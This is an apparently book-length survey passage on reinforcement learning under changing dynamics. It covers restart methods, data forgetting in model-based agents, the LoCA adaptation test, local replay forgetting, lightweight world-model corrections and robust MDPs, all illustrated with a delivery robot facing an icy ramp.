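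Their method, MASTER, reaches the better rate without knowing the number or size of the changes. It runs several copies of an existing learning algorithm for different lengths of time. This algorithm works in a nearly constant environment and predicts an optimistic upper limit on the reward it can earn. In a block of 1,024 steps, for example, one copy covers the whole block, and a 16-step copy starts in each 16-step slot with a probability of about 1/8. Of the copies scheduled at a given step, the one with the shortest duration chooses the action while the others pause. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, while long ones can detect small changes.

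MASTER restarts from scratch if either of two tests fails. The first fails if a copy has earned clearly more than the lowest upper limit predicted so far in the block, which happens if an option has improved, as when the ice melts. The second fails if rewards have fallen further below the predicted limits than normal learning would explain, as when the ice forms. The short copies repeat the exploration that a long-running copy has stopped doing, so the method can detect a thaw that it would miss if it only monitored the current route.

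For tasks divided into episodes, Wei and Luo prove that MASTER's dynamic regret is at most about the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T. No method can improve on these rates, even if it is given L and Δ. In a single continuous run, which is the setting of SWUCRL2-CW, the bound has an additional term of T^(3/4) unless MASTER is given the largest diameter or the amount of change.

These rates leave out constants and logarithms, which are enormous. In a run of a million steps, MASTER's threshold is at least 15.6 for detecting an improvement and at least 5.2 for a deterioration. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can trigger a restart in a run of that length. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that both tests can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion steps, which would take the delivery robot about 3,400 years at 1,000 deliveries a day. For the simplest choice between two actions,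 the minimum is 143 billion steps. For runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, the regret bound is larger than the highest possible regret.

In practice, MASTER therefore behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Gerogiannis and colleagues also simulated single-state problems with abrupt changes, and methods that restarted when a test detected a change consistently did better than MASTER. These tests were designed for abrupt changes, so the simulations do not show which approach is better under gradual drift.

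### Restarts without a model

A model-free agent can restart too, by resetting its table of action values. RestartQ-UCB, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this on a fixed schedule. It raises every value to the highest return possible in the remaining steps of an episode, so the agent explores everything again. The algorithm's regret also grows roughly as T^(2/3), and it avoids the memory and computation that a model needs.

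Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these restarts discard too much and often come at the wrong time. They propose three changes:

- A partial restart raises each value only as far as the environment could have changed it. If the rewards are fixed, the transition budget is 0.7 and the highest optimal value is 4, this is at most 0.5 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.4.
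- An adaptive restart happens only if the agent expects it to pay off. Suppose the agent earned 20 while first learning the task, later reached 100 over the same number of episodes, and now earns 60. If ten such periods remain, carrying on would earn 600, while a restart should earn 20 + 9 × 100 = 920. With only two periods left, both options earn 120, so the agent does not restart.
- A selective restart adjusts only the values along the path that led to a surprising result.

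The tests used a small random environment and a "combination lock" task in which rewards are hard to find. Compared with RestartQ-UCB, partial and adaptive restarts together reduced dynamic regret by 74% in the random environment and by 45% in the lock task with abrupt changes. Selective restarts, combined with a faster learning algorithm, reduced it by 91% in the lock task, though part of that gain may come from the algorithm.

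Each method has a weakness. Partial restarts require the variation budget as an input. Only falling rewards trigger adaptive restarts, so a thaw would not trigger one while the robot uses the corridor. Selective restarts use a heuristic formula, and their regret started to grow after several thousand episodes. The experiments had only five runs per setting. They also included no model-based agent, so they do not show whether it is better to restart with or without a model.

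### Why Gaussian process variance does not register drift

Most of the methods above with regret guarantees use tables or simple formulas. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends forgetting to continuous states and actions. It builds on SOMBRL, the optimistic planner with a bonus for epistemic uncertainty.

The variance of a Gaussian process does not depend on the outcomes or their age, so it stays low after a change. Suppose the robot has made 100 crossings with identical parcels, and its model has a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The standard deviation of its estimate of the average slide is about 0.03. If ice then increases the average slide by 1 unit, the estimate is wrong by more than 30 standard deviations. Ten crossings on the ice reduce the error only to 0.91, which is still about 30 standard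 deviations. They also reduce the standard deviation slightly, so the agent appears more certain of an estimate that is still wrong.

With a constant environment, the error at a state and action z is at most βσ(z) with high probability, where σ is the standard deviation and β sets the width of the confidence interval. For episode n and a model trained on episodes m to n − 1, Iten and colleagues add a term for drift:

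|fₙ(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) + ξ Σₛ ‖fₛ₊₁ − fₛ‖.

Here μ is the model's prediction, fₛ describes the true dynamics in episode s, and the sum covers all changes from episode m to episode n. The double bars denote a norm associated with the kernel, which measures the size of each change. Keeping older data increases the drift term because it adds changes to the sum and because ξ grows with the number of episodes kept.

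Forgetting shortens the period of miscalibration but does not prevent it. If the robot keeps only the last 20 crossings, the standard deviation of its estimate is about 0.07. After ten crossings on the ice, half the window is still out of date and the error is 0.5, or about seven standard deviations, and only after 20 are all the data current.

The drift also adds a term to the error in a policy's predicted return, but the bound on this term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy looks best. The agent can therefore use SOMBRL's planning rule unchanged and only has to limit its data. R-OMBRL empties the data buffer every H episodes, and SW-OMBRL keeps the last w episodes. Removing old data also raises the variance again, which restores the exploration bonus.

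### Choosing the reset period

Iten and colleagues prove that the dynamic regret of R-OMBRL over N episodes is at most about

N√(γ³/H) + γH^(3/2)P,

ignoring logarithms and the dependence on episode length. P is the variation budget, and γ measures how much H episodes of data can reveal about the dynamics. For SW-OMBRL, w replaces H.

The left-hand term is the loss from learning. Total uncertainty grows roughly as √H within each period of H episodes, and there are N/H periods, so this loss is proportional to N/√H. The right-hand term is the loss from drift. Each change affects predictions for up to H episodes, and ξ contributes another factor of about √H.

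For common kernels, γ grows slowly. If we leave it out and set N = 10,000 and P = 1, the bound is about 3,200 for H = 10, 2,000 for H = 100 and 32,000 for H = 1,000. Choosing H in proportion to √N makes the learning part grow as N^(3/4) and the drift part as PN^(3/4). With γ included, Iten and colleagues choose H in proportion to γ^(1/4)N^(1/2) and obtain a regret of about

γ^(11/8)(1 + P)N^(3/4).

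If P is constant, the average loss per episode falls roughly as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many episodes. The average loss also approaches zero if P grows only logarithmically with N. If a motor wears by the same amount in every episode, P grows in proportion to N, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

If the agent keeps all its data, H equals N and the drift part of the regret bound becomes γN^(3/2)P. Iten and colleagues conclude that an agent has to limit old data to keep its regret low. A large upper bound does not prove that the regret is large, so the case against keeping everything also depends on experiments.

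### Experiments with weakening motors

Iten and colleagues first tested their methods with Gaussian processes on Pendulum, a task where the agent must swing up and balance a pole. After ten episodes, they gradually halved the maximum torque. Across five runs, SOMBRL's regret kept growing at a steady rate, while R-OMBRL and SW-OMBRL recovered.

For larger tasks, an ensemble of five neural networks replaced the Gaussian process. Soft resets periodically moved the weights of the model and policy 20% of the way towards new random values. Larger resets reduced performance, especially when applied to the policy.

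The experiments compared SOMBRL with two methods that forget old data, using Pendulum, the running robot HalfCheetah and the one-legged robot Hopper, with three rates of motor decay for each. SOMBRL accumulated much more regret than the other two methods. In further tests, all three methods did about equally well while the dynamics were constant, but SOMBRL fell behind once the motors began to weaken. The soft resets may account for some of the difference in these simulations.

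The test on a physical radio-controlled car avoided this complication because the methods differed only in their data buffers. The car had to park by drifting sideways into a space. After episode 14, the researchers reduced its maximum throttle to 25% over three episodes, so drifting no longer worked and the car had to park normally. After 30 episodes, R-OMBRL could park the car, but SOMBRL could not. The comparison used six random seeds.

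The timing favoured R-OMBRL, however. It reset every 15 episodes, so it deleted the data from the faster car just as the throttle began to fall. If the change had come soon after a reset, the agent would have trained on a mixture of old and new data for most of the next 15 episodes.

The researchers also tuned the reset period and window length for each simulated task, using values from 20 episodes for Pendulum to 1,200 for the walking robot Walker2d. A robot facing an unfamiliar change could not tune them this way. In all the tests, motor power fell and then levelled off. Iten and colleagues leave sudden changes, cyclic changes and automatic window selection to future work. Cyclic changes could be harder for these methods, because an agent that has deleted its data from last winter has to relearn how to move on ice.

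## Adapting neural world models to a change

Emptying the replay buffer removes stale data, but a neural world model also needs old data to keep its predictions accurate for places the agent has not visited recently. New ramp crossings change only the ramp's entries in a table of counts, but a neural network's predictions all depend on shared weights, so training only on ramp crossings can spoil the predictions for the corridor. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. After a local change, the agent has to correct its model in one place without damaging it elsewhere, and then revise its policy for the whole environment.

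### The Local Change Adaptation test

The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues introduced in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), checks whether an agent can do this. It follows experiments in neuroscience that separate model-based from habitual behaviour in people and animals. The environment has two targets at opposite ends, and reaching either one ends the episode. The test has three phases:

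| Phase | Where the agent trains | Reward at target 1 | Reward at target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everywhere | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Only close to target 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Everywhere | 1 | 2 |

In Phase 2, every episode starts close to target 1, behind a one-way boundary that keeps the agent from leaving. The agent can see that the reward there has dropped but sees nothing of the rest of the environment. Suppose it later starts 10 steps from target 1 and 20 steps from target 2, with a discount factor of 0.97. Before the change, target 1 was worth 3.0 from there and target 2 1.1. Now target 1 is worth only 0.8, so the agent should head for target 2 instead. An agent with a good model can work this out before Phase 3 begins. A model-free agent has updated its values only near target 1, so it has to learn the new route from experience.

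The definition of a local change covers both rewards and transitions, but van Seijen and colleagues changed only the rewards in this test. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about stale transition estimates. An iced ramp, which changes the transitions, similarly requires an agent to correct one part of its model and work out the consequences elsewhere.

The score, called the LoCA regret, adds up the training steps in Phase 3, weighting each by the share of test episodes that fail to reach target 2. An ideal agent scores zero. In a small grid, an agent that learned a tabular model and solved it by value iteration scored zero, even when the researchers slowed its learning or added irrelevant information to the state. An agent with the same kind of model that updated only the value of its current state scored 1.72, compared with 14.92 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method.

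The researchers then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. MuZero adapted better than Sarsa(λ), a model-free agent, but not as well as an ideal model-based agent would. Its best score was equivalent to failing every test episode for 2,240 training steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Searching five steps ahead instead of three helped MuZero learn the task from scratch but did not help it adapt. PlaNet, an agent that searches for action sequences in a learned latent model, could not solve the task, so it received no score.

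### Inadequate models and inadequate planning

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They measure the average return from starting points all over the environment, without waiting for Phase 2 to end. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible return in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. If it never masters Phase 1, the test is inconclusive.

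The first experiment compared three tabular agents in a grid where a quarter of the moves go in a random direction. All three learned about equally fast in Phase 1, but only one passed Phase 2. That agent had a one-step model and updated the values of randomly chosen states, so the lower reward could affect value estimates throughout the grid.

Another agent had the same model but updated only the value of its current state. During Phase 2 it was always near target 1, so the values elsewhere stayed out of date. The remaining agent updated the values of random states but used a model that predicted two steps ahead. Two-step predictions depend on how the agent chooses its next action, and this model had learned from a policy that headed for target 1. Outside the area around target 1, it kept predicting the results of that old policy.

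An agent with a partly corrected model can perform worse than one with no model. In Phase 2, both failing agents earned less than model-free Sarsa(λ), which still went to target 1 and collected the reward of 1. The failing agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) sort such failures into two broad causes, an inadequate model and inadequate planning. The agent that updated only its current state had inadequate planning, and the one with the two-step model had an inadequate model. Wan and colleagues think inadequate planning also partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero updates its value function only for states in the episodes it has experienced.

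### The dilemma of the replay buffer

PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed to adapt because of their models. Wan and colleagues tested them on Reacher, where the agent sees an image of a two-part arm and has to hold the arm's tip on a target. Both agents learned Phase 1 but failed Phase 2, whether the researchers kept everything in the replay buffer or emptied it at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement.

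DreamerV2's reward predictions show that the two versions failed for different reasons. With the full buffer, the model still overestimated the reward at target 1 because it kept training on old episodes in which that reward was 4. This version also did badly in Phase 3, when it could move everywhere again. With the emptied buffer, the model predicted the reward at target 1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong.

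The delivery robot would face the same dilemma. Suppose its buffer holds 10,000 transitions, 1,000 from the ramp and 9,000 from the rest of the building, with old and new ones evenly mixed. After the ramp ices over, an operator has the robot practise only there. A standard buffer drops its oldest transition whenever a new one arrives, so it changes as follows, counting each crossing as one transition:

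| New ramp crossings | Share of the ramp data from before the ice | Transitions left from the rest of the building |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% | 8,100 |
| 5,000 | 9% | 4,500 |
| 9,000 | 1% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0 |

The last stale crossing leaves the buffer together with the last trip through the corridor. A smaller buffer discards the stale crossings sooner, but it also loses the corridor data sooner. Before all the old data are gone, there may be a period when the ramp data are mostly current and enough of the other data remain. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues observed such a period in a small grid world. With the two largest standard buffers, the agent came close to the best return in Phase 2, then got worse again as the older data disappeared.

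Wan and colleagues showed that a simpler model can avoid the dilemma. They used a version of Dyna with a linear model, in which each input activates only a few features, so learning about one situation hardly affects the predictions for others. The original algorithm still failed because it planned from inputs that did not correspond to real states. When they made it plan from states the agent had visited, it came close to the best return in Phase 2 of a Mountain Car test. The same approach failed with neural networks in place of the linear functions, at every buffer size they tried. If Phase 2 went on long enough, the network forgot the reward at target 2 entirely.

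### Local forgetting

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues change which transitions the buffer drops. When a new transition arrives, their local forgetting (LOFO) buffer looks for stored transitions that started from similar states. If there are already enough of these, it deletes the oldest of them. With a limit of 1,000 transitions for the area around the ramp, the delivery robot would replace all its stale crossings after 1,000 new ones and keep all 9,000 transitions from elsewhere. It would not need an alarm or have to know when the ice formed.

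The method needs a measure of similarity, because two images that look alike may show places far apart. The agent first moves at random and trains a network f that gives each state a short code. If s′ is one step from s, and the states s̄ in a random sample are not, training minimizes

‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)²,

where β is a positive constant. The left-hand part pulls neighbouring states together, and the right-hand part keeps the others at a distance. The agent then stops training f and uses distances between codes to decide which transitions are close to a new one.

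In Mountain Car and the small grid world, a neural Dyna-Q agent with this buffer passed the test, while agents with standard buffers did not. In Mountain Car, this buffer needed only about 30,000 transitions, whereas the best standard buffer kept all 4.5 million.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting single transitions would leave gaps. The researchers therefore kept the sequences and marked the old rewards as unusable. With this modification, both agents came close to the best return in Phase 2 of the Reacher test. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at target 1. With a large standard buffer, it predicted about 2.5, and with a small one, it predicted the reward at target 1 correctly but forgot target 2.

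This version would not work unchanged on an icy ramp. Marking a reward as unusable stops the model from learning the old reward, but the model still learns the old transitions from the old sequence. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, and they note that when transitions change, the distances between states may change too. If someone locks the door between two neighbouring rooms, the rooms become far apart, but a similarity measure from before the change still counts them as close. The measure also depends on random movement reaching all the relevant places, which it may not do in a large building. In its simplest form, the method also compares every new transition with the whole buffer.

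### Partial models

An agent can also divide the model itself by region. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) give each region its own model and data. After a change, the agent clears the data for the affected region and retrains only that region's model, so the other models' predictions stay the same.

In the LoCA test, the agent forms the regions by grouping states with similar rewards. It consistently found three: target 1, target 2 and everything else. It also trains a classifier to recognize rewards unlike those it has seen. When one appears, the agent checks which region it came from and updates that region's model.

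Three complete models took three times as much memory and computing time as one. Another version uses a single network with a separate reward output for each region, and after a change it trains only the affected output. It needed about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. Both versions passed the Mountain Car and grid tests and adapted much faster than local forgetting. The single-network version did the same for PlaNet and Dreamer on Reacher.

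Alver and colleagues also made the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and, in one variant, making the area around target 1 slippery in Phase 2, so that the agent slipped with probability 0.2. They report a similar pattern of results. The slippery variant is the closest the LoCA experiments come to a changed transition model, but it does not show that the agents learned the new transitions, because the reward at target 1 still fell from 4 to 1, which was enough reason to go to target 2. The version of the agent that needs less computation could not have learned about the slipping after the change, because it froze the parts of the network that predict the next state.

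Grouping by reward would also be a poor way to divide a building. The foot of the ramp and the entrance to the corridor both give no reward, so they would share a model even though ice affects only one of them.

The failures of MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 do not show how later agents would do on the same test.

### Keep the data, replace the model or forget

Yang compared three responses to changed transitions in DreamerV3. Here the change was global, because doubling gravity or halving the strength of the motors affects every step a walking robot takes. After training a simulated walker for 150,000 frames, Yang made copies of the agent and applied one response to each:

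- **Keep everything.** The agent goes on training with its full replay buffer.
- **Replace the dynamics model.** The agent resets the networks that predict the next internal state and the rewards, but keeps its encoder and policy.
- **Discard old data.** The agent keeps all its networks and cuts the buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000. New experience then pushes out the remaining old data within about 10,000 frames.

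The mean returns after the change were:

| Change | Frames since the change | Keep everything | Replace the dynamics model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The agent that kept everything did not improve within 90,000 frames. If its buffer dropped nothing, more than 60% of its data at the end of the test still came from before the change. Replacing the dynamics model led to a second collapse because the new model had to learn from scratch. Discarding data avoided this collapse but later led replacement by only a small margin. With weak motors, the lead was 56, 23 and 2 points in the three runs, and Yang treats the later results as a tie.

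Yang's explanation is that the change alters how the robot moves but not its sensor readings at a given position, so the encoder remains useful and only the dynamics need relearning. This may not hold for ice, which can also change the robot's camera images.

Discarding old data was harmful when the change was milder. With gravity at 1.5 times its normal value, the agent that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the agent that discarded data levelled off at about 716. Yang attributes this gap to the loss of old data that were still largely valid. The smaller buffer may also have contributed, since its limit of 10,000 transitions apparently stayed in place and removed good new data as well.

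The evidence comes from one walking task, with three runs per response. All the runs started from the same trained agent, so they do not show how much the results vary between agents. In the main comparison, Yang triggered each response at the known moment of the change. When the agent's own detector triggered the forgetting under doubled gravity, forgetting still beat keeping everything by about 203 points in the later period, the same margin as in the main comparison. The best return, 459, was about half the level before the change. The comparison did not include an agent trained from the start under doubled gravity, so it is unclear how much of that gap comes from incomplete adaptation and how much from the harder task.

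Yang suggests that an agent could forget more after a larger change, but the size of a change does not determine whether old data will be useful again. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training on the full history with training on fixed windows of recent data, and concludes that the size of the change alone is not enough to choose between them. For example, if a ramp freezes every night and thaws every morning, yesterday's daytime crossings are a better guide to this afternoon than last night's crossings.

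*ARROW* (2026) trains a DreamerV3-style agent on data from two equally large buffers, one holding the latest 262,000 observations and the other a random sample of everything the agent has experienced. This protects what the agent learned in earlier tasks, but the random sample also contains old crossings that no longer match the ice. Unlike local forgetting, which spreads the data over places, this method spreads them over time.

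### Leaving most of the model fixed

Retraining a whole world model takes thousands of steps, during which the agent may behave badly. Some newer methods therefore keep most of the trained model as it is and learn only a correction. Four of them, from 2025 and 2026, differ in what they adjust:

| Method | What changes | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDRAW | An added correction to the predicted internal state | A small dataset from the changed environment | Makes no further corrections while the agent is acting |
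| AdaJEPA | Selected layers of the model | The latest transitions and computing time for training | The best layers to adjust vary between tasks |
| Sandwich-Residuals | Small added networks before and after the predictor | The latest transitions and computing time for training | Cannot restore information that the encoder loses |
| ε-WM | Short-term memories and the weights of several fixed models | Advance training on many kinds of change | Does not yet work with images |

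The descriptions of ReDRAW and AdaJEPA come from *Sandwich-Residuals* (Soni, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), which builds on both ideas. AdaJEPA and Sandwich-Residuals use a world model that predicts image codes without reconstructing the images, and they plan towards an image of the goal by model-predictive control. After taking the first few actions of a plan, the agent compares the code of the new image with the predicted code. It then makes one small training update to reduce the prediction error on its five latest transitions, and replans with the adjusted model.

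Adapting in this way requires no rewards and no alarm. In AdaJEPA, the update adjusts either the first or the last block of the predictor, together with the final part of the encoder. That amounts to between 3.7 and 9.9 million weights in these tests. Sandwich-Residuals leaves all the original weights alone and adjusts about 100,000 new ones. For example, it replaces the code a of an action with

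a + r(a, b),

where b describes the current state of the robot's body and r is a linear correction that starts at zero. If a motor has lost half its strength, r can learn to make the predictor treat each command as a weaker one. Similar corrections apply to the image code before prediction and to the predicted codes afterwards.

Soni and colleagues tested four simulated tasks, in which an agent moves through a maze or pushes a block into position. The success rates, in percent, include these:

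| Condition | No adaptation | AdaJEPA, last block | AdaJEPA, first block | Sandwich-Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 50 times the joint damping | 46.4 | 52.0 | 59.2 | 66.0 |
| Maze, 10 times the body density | 38.0 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 40.4 |
| Pushing, controller gain doubled | 53.2 | 80.8 | 91.2 | 88.4 |
| Pushing, blurred images | 50.4 | 69.2 | 82.8 | 72.8 |
| Pushing, block recoloured red | 14.0 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
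| Average of all 21 conditions | 49.2 | 63.4 | 68.2 | 65.0 |

When the physics changed, the small corrections worked about as well as the better version of AdaJEPA. They did worse when the images changed, because the frozen encoder had lost or distorted information that later corrections could not recover. No method worked well with the red block.

Much of the average gain from Sandwich-Residuals came from correcting errors the model already had, rather than from adapting to change. Six of the 21 conditions used the original task or a block shape from the training data, so they involved no change. In those six, Sandwich-Residuals raised the success rate by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 13 points in the other 15.

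With blurred images and doubled controller gain, removing the correction to the actions, which has only 210 weights, reduced success in the pushing task from 87.6% to 77.6%. In the maze, with blurred images and heavy damping, removing that correction made little difference, but removing the corrections after the predictor reduced success from 65.6% to 56.4%. A designer who does not know what will change therefore has reason to include both kinds of correction.

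The results were weaker on a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. Sandwich-Residuals succeeded in 60.0% of episodes on average and the unadapted model in 58.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Both versions of AdaJEPA did slightly worse than the unadapted model. None of the tests used a physical robot, and each change stayed roughly constant within an episode.

Both methods also discard their corrections at the end of every episode. This prevents a bad correction from lasting, but if each delivery is an episode, the robot has to learn about the ice again on every trip. Soni and colleagues suggest keeping corrections between episodes when a change persists. Adapting only a small number of weights does not reduce computation proportionally, because each update still has to pass through the full predictor.

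### Fixed experts with fast and slow corrections

A single model trained in advance on many conditions may still need later adaptation, because it may settle on an average that fits none of them. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the likely reason that a model trained on all versions of a task for the four-legged robot Go1 performed poorly. The robot had to run in two different directions, and the model was good at neither.

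ε-WM, the world model by Zhang and colleagues, instead combines three expert networks that stay fixed after training. Each has its own fast correction, which fades, and its own slow correction, which lasts. The agent also gives more weight to the experts that have predicted best in the current conditions. While the agent is operating, prediction errors update the corrections and weights through networks trained for this purpose, so the agent does no gradient training at all.

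ε-WM took the last 64 steps as input and predicted the next 40, or two seconds, without new observations. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ten other models, nine of about the same size and one with no fixed number of parameters. The simulated changes included failed joints, heavier loads and altered friction. Averaged over several forecast lengths, ε-WM's error was 16% to 34% lower than that of the best alternative on each simulated dataset. On recordings of real aircraft with engine or control faults, it was at least 13% lower.

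Removing the fast correction raised errors one step ahead by 5% to 61% but hardly changed errors 40 steps ahead. Removing the slow correction raised errors 40 steps ahead by 10% to 38%. In three of the simulations, the slow memory moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four steps before it. A brief disturbance did not make it move farther in these simulations.

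Most of this evidence concerns prediction. In the one control test, a simulated running robot lost the use of a joint. All the models used the same planner, and ε-WM earned the highest return, 93.1 compared with 79.3 for the next best. Models that predicted better generally earned higher returns, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

ε-WM learns how to correct itself from training sequences that contain changes, so it needs many examples of altered dynamics before deployment. It still had the lowest error when gravity, damping and body mass varied beyond the range in its training data, but its lead over the next best model shrank to about 6%. It also clears its memories before reading each new set of 64 steps, which cover 3.2 seconds. A delivery robot could use those steps to notice that its wheels are slipping and adjust its predictions for the rest of the crossing. By the next delivery, it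 would have forgotten the ice and would have to drive onto the ramp to discover it again.

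## Avoiding unsafe actions when the transition estimate may be wrong

The policy with the highest expected return may still occasionally cause serious harm. Suppose the delivery robot can also take a shortcut through a busy lobby. It earns 10 if the parcel arrives, but on one trip in 1,000 it knocks someone over, for which the designer has set a reward of −1,000. The average reward is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9, so the robot chooses the lobby over the ramp and the corridor, even though at 1,000 deliveries a day it would knock over an average of one person a day.

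Counting also tends to miss such accidents. The robot has a 37% chance of making 1,000 trips through the lobby without one, and its maximum-likelihood estimate of the risk is then zero. At 95% confidence, 1,000 trips without an accident are still compatible with a risk of up to 0.3% per trip.

### Harm that cannot be undone

So far, the robot has received a reward of −40 for a fall on the ramp and then carried on working. If a fall destroys the robot, it also loses all its future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, taking the corridor forever is worth 500. Crossing the ramp once earns 50p − 40 on average, and with probability p the robot survives and can take the corridor from then on, which is worth 0.99 × 500 = 495. The ramp is therefore better only if 545p − 40 > 500, which raises the threshold for p from 0.9 to 0.991.

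Overestimating p also does much more harm when the robot can't recover from falls. If the true p is 0.95 and the robot's estimate is 0.995, the robot values a lifetime on the ramp at about 650, but the true value is 126. It therefore chooses the ramp and loses 374 compared with staying in the corridor. If the robot can recover from falls, the same error does no harm, because the ramp is the better route anyway.

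The robot can't learn from this mistake either. If it relies only on its own crossings, its data contain no falls, so its maximum-likelihood estimate of p is 1 until the crossing that destroys it. On an icy ramp with p = 0.6, the robot makes 2.5 crossings on average, including the one that destroys it.

### Limits on expected cost

Designers can measure harm as a cost, separate from reward, so that a high average reward doesn't hide it. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost per episode below a budget d. For example, a collision might add 1 to the cost, regardless of how much reward the agent earns by risking it.

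The constraint still limits only the average cost. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the usual limit is an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. An agent that incurs a cost of 500 in one episode out of 20 and none in the others meets this limit exactly. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* argues that limits on expected cost are insufficient for problems such as collision avoidance, where one violation can be catastrophic.

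A model-based agent also has to predict the cost with its transition model. If it overestimates p, it underestimates the number of falls and may choose a policy that exceeds the budget.

### Robust Markov decision processes

One way to account for errors in the model is to plan for the worst transition probabilities that are still plausible. Iyengar and, in separate work, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the theory of such robust Markov decision processes in 2005. Instead of a single estimated row for each state and action, the agent has a set P(s, a) of plausible rows. It looks for the policy with the highest value when the environment always uses the least favourable row from each set:

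V(s) = maxₐ min_{p ∈ P(s, a)} Σₛ′ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Value iteration still works with the minimum, because each sweep still shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. If each set contains all rows within a fixed L1 distance of the estimate, the minimum is also easy to compute. The planner moves as much probability as the set allows from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. UCRL2, the optimistic method from earlier, shifts probability in the opposite direction.

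If the sets contain the true rows, the robust policy's real value is at least as high as its worst-case value. This holds even if the row changes at every step, as long as it stays within the sets. But if the set for the ramp is wide enough to include ice, the robot will never use the ramp, even in summer.

The state-by-state calculation requires rectangularity, which means that the row for each state and action can vary independently of all the others. Suppose a route crosses both the ramp and a yard. In frost, the robot gets over the ramp with probability 0.6 and the yard with probability 0.95. In a thaw, the yard turns to mud and the two probabilities swap. Either way, the robot completes the route with probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. A rectangular set allows frost on the ramp and mud in the yard on the same trip, so the planner uses a worst-case probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

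Robust planning with rectangular uncertainty sets allows every row of the transition matrix to take its worst plausible values at once, even when that combination is impossible, so critics complain that it is too cautious. Linking the rows through a shared cause, such as the weather, removes the impossible combinations but makes the problem computationally intractable in general. Some methods compromise by limiting how many rows can be bad at once, or by averaging over the worst few percent of plausible models instead of using the single worst one. One argument for keeping rectangular sets is that treating errors as independent can be too optimistic, since a cold night may ice over every ramp in a building.

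Caution also costs less as data accumulate and the sets shrink. How quickly this happens depends on the method for choosing the sets.

### A cautious robot on the ramp

Suppose falls are recoverable again, and the robot calculates a 95% confidence interval for p with Hoeffding's inequality, a concentration bound for averages. After n crossings, the lower end of the interval is

p̂ − √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)).

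The robot uses this lower bound instead of p̂ and takes the ramp if the bound is above 0.9. The table below shows the results for a record with 95% arrivals. The last two columns give the number of further crossings before the robot abandons the ramp if the ramp ices over and p falls to 0.6.

| Earlier crossings | Lower bound for p | Worst-case reward on the ramp | Cautious robot's choice | Crossings on ice, cautious robot | Crossings on ice, certainty equivalence |
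|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.7 | Corridor | 0 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.907 | 5.4 | Ramp | 22 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 0.936 | 6.8 | Ramp | about 1,190 | 1,667 |

With 100 crossings, the robot takes the corridor and gives up an average of 2.5 per delivery if the true p is 0.95. Because it avoids the ramp, it collects no new data there and will keep taking the corridor unless someone else supplies more.

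With 1,000 crossings, the interval runs from 0.907 to 0.993. Once the ramp ices over, the true value is 0.6, far below this narrow interval. The interval implies an average reward of at least 5.4 per crossing, but the robot averages −10.

Caution helps a little at this point. The lower bound is only just above 0.9, so 22 crossings on the ice are enough to push it below the threshold. But the gap between the estimate and the lower bound shrinks as the robot's record grows. With a record of 10,000 crossings, the robot falls about 475 times before it switches, compared with 667 times under certainty equivalence. The interval measures only how well the robot knows the average success rate over its record, so it cannot protect the robot from a change that the record does not contain.

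### Safe sets from confidence bounds

A cautious agent stays cautious if it collects no new data. Safe exploration methods address this by gathering data where the agent already knows it can operate safely, then using those data to enlarge the safe area. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues developed an influential early version in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They count a state as safe if the policy can return the system from that state to a target, such as a pendulum standing upright.

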